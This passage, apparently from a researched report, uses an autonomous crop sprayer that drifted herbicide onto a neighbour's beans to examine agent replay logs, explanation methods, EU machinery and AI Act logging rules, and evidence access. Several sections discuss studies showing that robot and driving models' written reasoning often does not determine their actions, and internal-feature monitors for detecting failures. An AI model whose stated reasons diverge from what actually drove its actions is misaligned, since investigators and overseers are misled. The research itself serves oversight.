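| 2. File name | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
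| 3. Nozzle command | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

An idle step now always scores zero, but so can a step that had an effect. In about one run in ten, the nozzle does the opposite of what the map indicates. A map reading of 1 then gives a high boom and a closed nozzle, while a reading of 0 gives a low boom and an open nozzle. The two effects cancel, leaving drift at 0.5 in both cases, so the map scores zero even though it affected both the boom and the nozzle. Holding the nozzle at its recorded setting reveals a direct effect of 0.25 in one direction or the other.

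Exact cancellation needs two equal and opposite influences, so it may be uncommon, but Mahale does not know how often it happens in real systems. Fixed rules cause a more ordinary problem. If the sprayer's software always opens the nozzle when the map value is 1, resampling that step gives the same result every time, so the test changes nothing and measures zero effect.

Two sound methods can also name different steps. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with the fresh-randomness problem by choosing the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. On 60 runs of the chain, this rule picked the nozzle command every time. Choosing the step with the largest effect under the original randomness picked the weed map in 52 of them. The first rule finds the point where the outcome was settled, and the second finds the step whose own choice made the most difference. The manufacturer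 might prefer the rule that picks the map, and the map's supplier the rule that picks the nozzle command, so a firm that files such a finding should have to state which question it answered.

### What a record needs for replay

Mahale lists twelve requirements for a record that can support this kind of analysis. The following are the most relevant to the sprayer:

| What to record | In the sprayer's case | Why a replay needs it |
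|---|---|---|
| The order of steps, and whose output each one used | The nozzle command used weed map 12 | Shows what to hold fixed and what to run again |
| Inputs and outputs, or hashes with the content kept elsewhere | The map and the camera frames | Gives the replay something to compare with |
| The key behind each random choice | The number that determined whether the nozzle followed the map | Separates idle steps from decisive ones |
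| Exact software and hardware versions | Detector 5.2 and the onboard computer model | Shows whether a difference came from the equipment |
| Outside data, with the time of reading | The wind at 02:14 | Keeps the replay in the same conditions |
| Commands that are unsafe to repeat | Opening a real nozzle | Stops a replay from spraying the field again |
| A shared job number, and who holds each part of the record | The farmer's, contractor's and weather service's logs | Lets an investigator join the pieces |

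Engineers can give each random choice its own key with almost no extra effort if they plan for it, but they can't add the keys afterwards. Each key must depend only on the job, the step and the replay number. If the software instead takes the next random number in sequence, one extra step in a replay will shift all the later numbers, and steps that had no effect will again appear to have decided the outcome.

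The most demanding requirement is to save the probability the software gave to each option when it chose. Without these probabilities, the estimates are still possible but less precise. Mahale has not tested the list on a working system. A record that met all twelve requirements would make attribution possible but would not guarantee its accuracy.

EU law does not yet require firms to keep even a basic log of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, postponed the logging obligation in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Du and Chen describe that obligation as already in force. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). AI requirements for machinery will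 be added separately to the machinery regulation, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

Even when the logging duty applies, it may not produce a record that anyone can replay. Mahale finds that the Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Providers of other systems can largely choose how much detail to log, and few would think to save random numbers.

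No single firm can meet the requirement for a joined-up record. The contractor can keep its own job plan and the sprayer's log, but it cannot make the weather service save the messages it sent or record why it sent none. The farmer could write a shared job number and a minimum storage period into the contracts before the season starts. The neighbour is not a party to those contracts, so she would have to rely on the farmer to ask for these terms.

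## Explaining an action and interpreting a model

A replay can identify the command that caused the damage, but if a neural network chose that command, the replay doesn't explain how. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by studying the network itself. People often ask "why did it do that?" when examining either the record or the network, but each can help answer a different question.

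| | Record of actions | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One event in the world | What a trained model computes, over many inputs |
| Question | What did the sprayer do at the boundary at 02:31? | What makes the network recognise a field edge or miss it? |
| Evidence | Time-stamped readings, commands and software versions | Weights, internal activity, and experiments that alter them |
| Audience | Investigators, inspectors, courts and affected people | Mainly developers and specialist auditors |
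| Typical failure | Entries are missing, overwritten or wrong | The account is incomplete, or changes with the analyst's choices |

Mahale finds a gap between the documentation and logging rules in the EU's AI Act. The documentation rules require a general description of how software components fit together, and the logging rules require a record of events. Neither requires a record of how the components worked together on a particular occasion.

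### The sprayer that failed to stop

Suppose the neighbour also finds wheel tracks running three metres into her beans. This sprayer uses a camera to find the edge of the field. A neural network scores each frame for how likely it is to show an edge ahead, and a written rule stops the machine when the score passes 0.5. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Position | Edge score | Nozzles | Command |
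|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:31:05 | 2 m inside the wheat | 0.22 | Open | Continue |
| 02:31:07 | At the boundary | 0.19 | Open | Continue |
| 02:31:10 | 3 m into the beans | 0.81 | Open | Stop |

These three lines show that the sprayer crossed the boundary at 02:31:07 with its nozzles open, and that the stopping rule worked as written, because the score stayed below 0.5 until it was too late. They don't show why the network gave a picture of a field edge a score of 0.19, and perhaps nobody at the software company knows. A court might not need to know why if the law makes the contractor answerable for driving a machine onto someone else's land.

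Now suppose instead that engineers have studied the network for months and found that it recognises an edge mainly by the strip of bare soil between two crops. The neighbour's beans grow right up to the wheat, so the network would probably miss the edge. The engineers could discover this without any data from that night. But if the recorder has overwritten that night's data, they can't show that the sprayer, rather than another machine, made the tracks, that its nozzles were open, or that the network was in control rather than a remote operator.

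### Asking why it did one thing instead of another

Software can build an explanation from a record that includes the goals and conditions behind each choice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how to do this for "belief-desire-intention" (BDI) programs, in which a programmer lists the goals, the plans that could achieve each goal, and the conditions each plan needs. A "belief" here is only a stored value, such as "the wind is below 4 m/s".

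Winikoff's example is an office agent that wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, use a machine in a colleague's office if she is there, or pay at a shop. It takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. The answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- The colleague, Ann, was not in her office.
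- It preferred its own card to someone else's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

A *contrastive* question names the alternative, such as "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?" Winikoff's method removes the factors that do not bear on that choice, leaving only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, contrastive answers were significantly shorter.

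The neighbour's question is contrastive too, because she wants to know why the sprayer carried on instead of stopping. It carried on because the edge score was 0.19 and the rule needed more than 0.5 to stop it. A short answer would leave out the farmer's order, the wind and the amount left in the tank, because they don't help explain why the sprayer failed to stop.

The short answer can also leave out the real mistake. Winikoff assumes that someone who asks about an action found nothing wrong with the earlier ones, so the method omits the conditions behind those. That is reasonable for an office worker who watched the agent, but the neighbour was asleep, and the cause may have been a camera setting that the contractor changed at 21:00. The method also requires the alternative to be one that the program could have chosen at that point. If nobody had programmed the sprayer to stop at an edge,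 the method could not explain why the sprayer carried on instead of stopping, although the missing option would be the fault.

### TRACE and the conditions that would have changed the action

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes storing the reason when the robot makes the decision. The framework, called TRACE, logs four kinds of information in each decision cycle:

1. **Perception:** the objects the robot detected, with the sensor readings that support each one
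2. **Estimates:** what it inferred from them, such as the risk of a collision
3. **Choice:** the action, the alternatives, the reason, and the conditions that would have led to a different action
4. **Execution:** how far the actual movement differed from the intended one

In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stops for a worker. The logged reason is "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70." The log also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2.0 metres, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2.

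A similar entry for the sprayer might read "Continue: edge score 0.19. Would stop if score exceeded 0.5." The neighbour's expert could test the condition by giving the rule a score of 0.6 and checking that it returns a stop command. She would also learn the threshold, which might be worth disputing. The entry would not show why the score was low.

TRACE would be practical to store. Temel estimates two to five kilobytes per decision at ten decisions a second, which comes to 0.6–1.4 GB for an eight-hour night. A 64 GB recorder could hold at least 44 nights.

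The evidence that TRACE makes decisions reconstructable is weaker. Temel ran 500 simulated decisions with deliberate faults, such as missing camera images and truncated reasons, and reports that 98.1% could be reconstructed. The same results list 23 decisions as incomplete, which would make it 95.4%. More importantly, the measure checks only that the log contains an action, some alternatives and a reason. A robot that logged "obstacle ahead" as its reason for every stop could still score 100%. Temel has not yet tested the framework on a physical robot or asked investigators whether they find the entries useful.

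### When the stated reason is the real one

Whether a logged reason is true of the computation depends largely on how the software produced it.

| How the software produces the reason | Does it report what determined the action? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the values and the rule that selected the action | Yes, for that step, if the logging code works | Run the rule again on the logged values |
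| A model writes the reason first, then uses the text as one input to the action | Perhaps | Change the text and see whether the action changes |
| A language model writes the reason afterwards, from the log | No, it is an interpretation of the log | Compare each statement with the log |

The sprayer's stopping rule fits the top row, but its edge detector fits no row because it produces only a score, without a reason. A manufacturer could add a language model that turned the log into a fluent paragraph about poor visibility, but the paragraph would be a guess unless the log recorded visibility.

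The middle row is the hardest to judge. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the robot selects its action. Text can be functional without being faithful. Their strict definition of faithfulness involves an intervention. For a single written reason, it reduces to

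p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where o is what the robot observes, z is the reason it wrote, z′ is a different reason that an experimenter substitutes, and a is the action. The equation means that once the experimenter has substituted a new reason, the action depends on that reason alone. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera images must have no other route by which to keep it in its lane.

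Few systems could meet this standard, and it may not be desirable for them to do so. The words "turn right" do not specify how sharply to turn, so a car needs its cameras for the details. Foutter and colleagues consider the full test impractical as a training objective. They instead check whether the scene, the description, the justification, the decision and the path are consistent with one another. They prove that faithful reasoning always passes this check, but unfaithful reasoning can also pass. For example, a model may choose its path directly from the images and separately write a justification that is consistent with it.

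In tests on 200 scenes, a driving model's path often improved after training that rewarded better driving, even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. A planner trained to be consistent scored 4% higher than a planner already trained to match its text to its actions. It also responded more to rare hazards edited into the images. This is encouraging for safety, but a higher consistency score does not show that the text determined the path.

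### Robots that write before they act

These distinctions matter because more robots now run on vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Some VLA models first write a few sentences of reasoning, which makes their logs much easier to read. An entry such as "edge of field ahead, so I will stop" looks like the explanation the neighbour needs.

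Researchers have devised several tests of whether a robot's written reasoning affects its actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) cuts the reasoning short after each step, makes the model act immediately, and measures how far the action differs from the one it would have taken with the full reasoning. A large difference suggests that the remaining text mattered. The difference was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning, probably because the developers had adapted it from a model that didn't need to write anything before acting.

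Driving models have had the most detailed test. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models while keeping the scene the same. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or rewrote it to give the wrong decision, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They then measured how far the planned path moved and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

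Three of the models ran on the same set of real driving events. The first two columns of results show how far the path moved on average, as a share of how far it moved when the cameras were blanked.

| Model | Wrong decision written in | Text deleted | Path ended on the side the text stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

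On another dataset, AutoVLA's path matched the direction stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet reversing the decision in the text changed the path less than deleting the text did, so the presence of text seems to have mattered more than its meaning. Someone reading AutoVLA's log would usually find a correct description of where the car went and could easily mistake it for the cause.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its path responded most to the meaning of the text, but the stated direction, left or right, barely predicted which side the path ended on. The measure may partly explain this because it uses only the path's endpoint, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right could still end up to the right. Even so, the model's typical "left" and "right" paths ended only one centimetre apart.

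Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images, such as a stopped truck named in the model's stated reason. The removed objects no longer appeared in the models' text, so the text did respond to the scene, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one case the written decision changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same.

Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and a car should probably not follow text that contradicts what its cameras show. But the less the text affects the car's path, the less an investigator can learn from the text about why the car moved.

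*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and how its behaviour would change without them. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well did not reliably plan better paths when the scene changed. Because this result compares models with one another, it can't show whether any one model's text determines its path, but it suggests that a convincing answer is poor evidence of sound driving.

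Some robots act on the reasoning they write. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that when a simulated robot arm received a wrong instruction, correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of its success rate. Faithfulness therefore has to be measured for each model, and probably again after each update.

### Looking inside the robot's model

If the written reason for an action may not be the real one, an engineer can look at the network's internal activity. Such analysis is recent in robotics. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), several influential robot-learning projects published pictures of what their models attended to, or statistics about the models' actions, but did not analyse the models' internal representations.

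Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, present one of the most complete attempts so far, a method called MIND. At each step, a layer of the network produces long lists of numbers. A single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name, because the network represents more quantities than it has numbers and mixes them together. MIND uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that rewrites each list x as a sum of "features":

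x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Each uᵢ is a fixed pattern, αᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the total size of the αs. As a result, nearly all the αs are zero at any moment, and the few patterns that remain are easier to study.

MIND then gives a feature a name from a predefined list of concepts, such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped", only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in runs not used to choose the name. For features that represent decisions, Ahmed and colleagues also force the feature on and watch the robot. In a model called OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%.

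This can separate failures that look the same from outside. When a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a camera can't show whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If the feature for "closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. An engineer studying the sprayer would similarly want to know whether the network never represented the edge or represented it but a later layer didn't use it. More training photographs of edges might help with the first problem but do little for the second.

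In simulation, on a model called π0.5, MIND detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used the model's raw internal activity detected 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On a physical robot, the main version's results could not be distinguished from chance, partly because operators cut off failing attempts within about two seconds. The best version caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove.

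MIND was much worse at identifying the type of failure. Its written diagnosis named the right category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and for 3 of 8 on the physical robot. Feature names can also mislead. In π0.5, forcing a feature on that was named for movement in one direction reduced the arm's movement that way from 36% of steps to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, but nobody could have predicted the reversal from the name.

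*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot can succeed at a task without a general understanding of it, so researchers should not expect its features to separate cleanly. The paper's method starts with events in recorded runs and looks for features that track them. An engineer could use it to search for a feature that becomes active whenever the sprayer stops at an edge, but would need recordings of many such stops.

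### The same model, different claims

A court or regulator would also want to know whether a second expert would reach the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports that a claim about a model's internal workings differed between the two analyses in 73.2% of pairs, even though the analyses were all defensible.

The model was GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to …", where the right answer is "Mary". Analysts explain such behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a subset of the model's internal connections that appears to produce it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in this analysis.

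An analyst's choices include how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect, and how large an effect must be to count. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the part of the model responsible and the circuit's size.

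The flip rate is the chance that two analyses chosen at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of analyses that contained a particular statement, the sum runs over all the statements, and N is 7,561. The most common statement, found in 41.1% of analyses, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers. The second most common, found in 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. These two statements contradict each other, and together with seven rarer ones they bring F to 73.2%.

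Much of the disagreement behind this figure is about the size of the circuit. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Circuits of equal size were more stable than random ones, so they carry information. More than half the combinations produced no circuit, and about half of the rest used the same measure of effect. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on another model.

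A flip rate of 27% would still trouble a court, because roughly one pair of experts in four would disagree about where in the model the behaviour arises. Experts would still often disagree if they all used the same measure of effect, the most influential choice, since fixing it left the original flip rate at 59.4%. Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a claim should state what share of defensible analyses supports it. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of those analyses would have to support the claim, and the most common claim here had about half that support.

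MIND has passed only a narrower test of stability. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the autoencoder twice from different random starting points, the two versions shared 81% to 83% of their named features. This suggests that the random starting point matters fairly little, but it does not show what would happen if another team chose a different layer or list of concepts. By contrast, two experts reading the sprayer's log would both find an edge score of 0.19 at 02:31:07, even if they disagreed about its importance.

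### What counts as a meaningful explanation in EU law

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked the firm that made the assessment to explain it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what such an explanation must contain under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

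The firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the firm. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The explanation's main purpose is to let her contest the decision.

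The words "actually applied" also matter in this case because the firm had sent the woman a score that suggested very good credit, although the real assessment had led to her rejection. The Court held that the firm must explain the difference. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

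By the same reasoning, a full log would not be an adequate explanation because it describes every step, and neither would a network's weights, because they amount to a formula. TRACE's conditions come closer to what the Court suggested. A paragraph of reasoning that did not drive the action might be concise and easy to understand, but it would not describe the procedure actually applied.

The neighbour probably can't rely on this ruling, because it concerns automated decisions about a person, made with that person's data, that have legal or similarly significant effects. The sprayer processed pictures of plants and made no decision about her. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which has its own limits. Still, the ruling is a useful guide to what she might ask the contractor to provide voluntarily: the score, the threshold, and what would have made the sprayer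 stop.

### Predicting the next failure

A record that the network missed one edge on one night may be enough to settle the neighbour's claim. But the contractor has another field to spray tomorrow, and can't tell from that record whether the network will miss the next edge.

The engineers' finding about bare soil would be valuable here. If the network relies on a strip of soil between crops, it will probably fail wherever two crops touch, including on farms where nothing has gone wrong yet. The contractor could check photographs of each field before accepting a job, and the software company could collect training images of the edges most likely to cause failures. A monitor like MIND might also raise an alarm in time to stop.

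The main objection is that ordinary testing could achieve much of this. A company could run the network on thousands of photographs of field edges and count its misses without understanding why they happened. For known conditions, this is likely to be cheaper and more convincing. Testing is weaker for conditions nobody has thought to photograph, and an account of what the network relies on can help the company decide which photographs to take.

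Such an account may also be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an analysis can find one internal pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. For example, the network might use crop height as well as soil, and so cope with some fields where the engineers expected it to fail and fail in others they had cleared. The review also finds that many methods scale poorly, and that explaining a model still falls short of guaranteeing its safety. It treats these as open problems, not fundamental barriers.

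For now, the contractor would be wise to treat the soil finding as a hypothesis to test and to add a written rule that stops the sprayer at a mapped boundary, regardless of the network's score.

If the recorder also kept the camera frames and an exact copy of the weights, an engineer could later recompute the network's internal activity at the boundary. A monitor could also store part of that activity directly. If it tracked 100 named features, recording whether each was active would take 100 bits, or about 13 bytes, per step. An investigator could then look up whether the feature named "edge ahead" was active at 02:31:07, but would also need evidence that the name is accurate in fields where the beans touch the wheat.

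## Who may read the record

The neighbour has none of the data an engineer would need to recompute what the network did at the boundary. The contractor and the manufacturer can usually read what the sprayer stores. Anyone else needs a legal right to see it, and most laws that require robots to keep records give that right to public authorities.

### Logs kept for the authorities

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require two kinds of log. The first is the five-year log of interventions and safety software versions described earlier. The second holds data on safety-related decisions for one year after collection, and is required only for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy.

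Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the Regulation's safety requirements, after a national authority has made a reasoned request. An inspector who doubts that the sprayer stops reliably at field edges could ask for the decision data, but the neighbour could not. If she complained to the authority, the logging rules would not oblige it to request the data or to show her what it received. The inspector would also be checking whether the machine met the safety requirements, not whether the contractor let herbicide drift onto her beans.

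A court hearing a claim for damages could read the word "exclusively" in the logging rules in two ways. The word could bar any other use of the data, including in such a claim. Or it could limit only what manufacturers must do for the authorities, leaving the court free to order a party to produce evidence as usual. The rules do not mention courts, so judges will have to settle the point.

The decision data may not exist. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a weed detector with fixed weights stops evolving when it leaves the factory. The duty to record this data also covers only software with a safety function, so, like the duty to identify software, it may not apply to the weed detector. The new rules do not apply to a sprayer sold before January 2027.

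They also exclude tractors, but not machinery mounted on a tractor. If the contractor had used a self-driving tractor with a sprayer on the back, the Regulation would cover the sprayer but not the software that steered the tractor over the boundary.

The Regulation requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to its operators. Machinery law defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. That includes an employee who refills the tank, but not a neighbour who never handles the machine.

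### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of logging duties for machinery. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and it requires both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, but only a few of its articles apply to Section B products, and those articles don't include the logging duties.

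The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that legislators wanted to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, so that a manufacturer would not need two separate assessments for one machine. It adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

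The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the delegated acts must reflect, including automatic logging, the provider's duty to keep logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, and Article 86, which gives some people a right to an explanation. The manufacturer of a sprayer sold in 2029 should therefore have to keep the logs it controls, but the contractor may have no matching duty under these rules, which is a serious gap if the only copy is on the contractor's machine.

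The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This strengthens the case for leaving out the weed detector, but not the edge detector, which keeps a heavy machine off land where people may be walking.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
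| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 20 January 2027 | The machinery regulation, with its two logs |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The latest date for AI requirements within the machinery regulation |

For about 18 months, new machines in the EU will have to meet the machinery regulation's logging rules but no requirements from the AI Act. The stated reason for the delays is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were not ready.

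### Explanations of decisions about people

Article 86 is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to answering the neighbour's "why" question, and it has formally applied since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current wording. A person can demand an explanation from a deployer if all of these conditions hold:

- The deployer took a decision to which the person was subject.
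- It based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
- The decision had legal effects on the person or affected them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to hand over a log.

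Annex III lists uses of AI, mostly in decisions about people. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the examples of employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. If a warehouse used AI to rate its staff from data that its transport robots collect, and a manager dismissed a worker because of a low rating, the worker could ask for an explanation under Article 86. If one of the same robots ran over the worker's foot, Article 86 would not help, because the robot's movement would not be a decision about the worker.

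For this reason, most physical acts of robots fall outside Article 86. A crop sprayer, for example, treats a plant, and Annex III does not list crop spraying. Article 86 also excludes point 2 of the Annex, where physical systems are most prominent. Point 2 covers AI safety components in critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers.

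The right also does not apply where EU law already provides an equivalent right elsewhere. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 therefore matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle the person to an explanation. The Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, for example, relied on the GDPR.

Even for decisions that clearly qualify, the right may have little force before December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the Act's general starting date of August 2026 unchanged, and Article 86 has no later date of its own. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until then. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by that date,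 unless the design later changes significantly, so an employer using an older system might argue that it owes no explanation even in 2028. A court could reject both arguments, since it would be odd for a right to take effect and then cover nothing for 16 months.

### The pesticide record

The neighbour has a better route through Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009, the EU's main law on pesticide products, which does not mention robots. Under Article 67, professional users must record the product name, time, dose, area and crop for each treatment and keep the record for at least three years. Third parties "such as the drinking water industry, retailers or residents" may ask the competent authority for this information.

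She can make the request without proof of damage, whether a person or a machine did the spraying. The answer could show that the contractor treated the wheat with a particular herbicide that night. A laboratory could then test her bean leaves for that substance instead of searching for hundreds. If the record named a product that does not harm beans, she would have good reason to suspect disease or a different field. Three years is also far longer than the few days or weeks that the sprayer's recorder might keep camera images.

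Article 67 requires the authority to provide access "in accordance with applicable national or Community law", so procedures and grounds for refusal differ between countries. The farmer or contractor normally keeps the record, and the authority may have to collect it before providing access. In 2021, the higher administrative court of the German state of Baden-Württemberg ruled in favour of a water supplier and an environmental group that had sought such data, even though the authorities did not already hold it.

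The required record is also less detailed than a robot's log. It need not include wind speed, nozzle positions or the distance to the boundary. A record that the contractor sprayed the wheat is consistent with herbicide on the beans but does not show how it got there. The user writes the record and could leave out a treatment or enter the wrong dose. A robot could fill in the record automatically, and an inspector could check the entry against the robot's log.

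Even so, Article 67 rightly names residents as possible readers and sends their requests through an authority, which can remove anything they should not see. The machinery regulation is wrong on this point, but legislators could apply Article 67's approach to the data on a sprayer's safety-related decisions.

### Evidence from a manufacturer

A claimant in court can sometimes get more than an authority would release. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a person claiming compensation for damage from a defective product presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.

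Leaf tests and the pesticide record might be enough to make the neighbour's claim plausible. She could then ask for the sprayer's log, the test results for its edge detector, and reports of similar failures on other farms. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which matters if the evidence is several million lines of sensor readings.

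Under the directive, if a defendant fails to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This applies whether or not the defendant acted in bad faith. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, the judge declined to treat the alleged defect as established after Tesla failed to produce its crash data.

But the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the neighbour grows beans only for sale, she cannot claim for them under the directive, so she cannot use its disclosure rule. She can claim if the beans are in her kitchen garden, and probably also if she sells most of the crop and her family eats the rest, because that use is not exclusively professional. The exclusion does not apply to personal injury, so a commercial grower who fell ill from the spray could claim for her illness but not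 for her crop.

The exclusion leaves the farmer next door, who is likely to suffer the largest losses from a faulty sprayer, with the weakest access to evidence about the fault. It reflects the directive's focus on consumers. Businesses can insure their crops or sue under national law, but neither option lets a small grower see the log before deciding whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

The directive also doesn't cover her complaints against the contractor. She can use it against the manufacturer and against the software company, as the maker of a component. If the machine worked as designed and the contractor had raised the wind limit too far, there may be no defect, and she would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. Whether she could see the contractor's log would then depend on national rules of evidence, which vary widely.

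### Crash reports in the United States

The US federal government publishes some of what companies report about automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver remains responsible. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.

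Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes that required a vehicle to be towed, and companies must report many less serious collisions monthly. The duty starts when the company has notice of the crash, which can come from the vehicle, a news report or a lawsuit. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

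The third amendment was issued in April 2025, has applied since 16 June 2025 and expires in April 2028. In 2026, NHTSA asked to extend the approval that allows it to collect the reports. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, called mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's safety mandate.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information:

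- the name or version of the automated system
- whether the vehicle was within the conditions for which the company designed the system
- the narrative, a written account of what happened

NHTSA still receives all three. It states that requests should be narrow and that it may reject them.

Tesla withholds nearly everything it is allowed to. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had submitted about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and had blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld essentially none of theirs. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla drivers probably cover far more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's, so the large number of reports does not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous.

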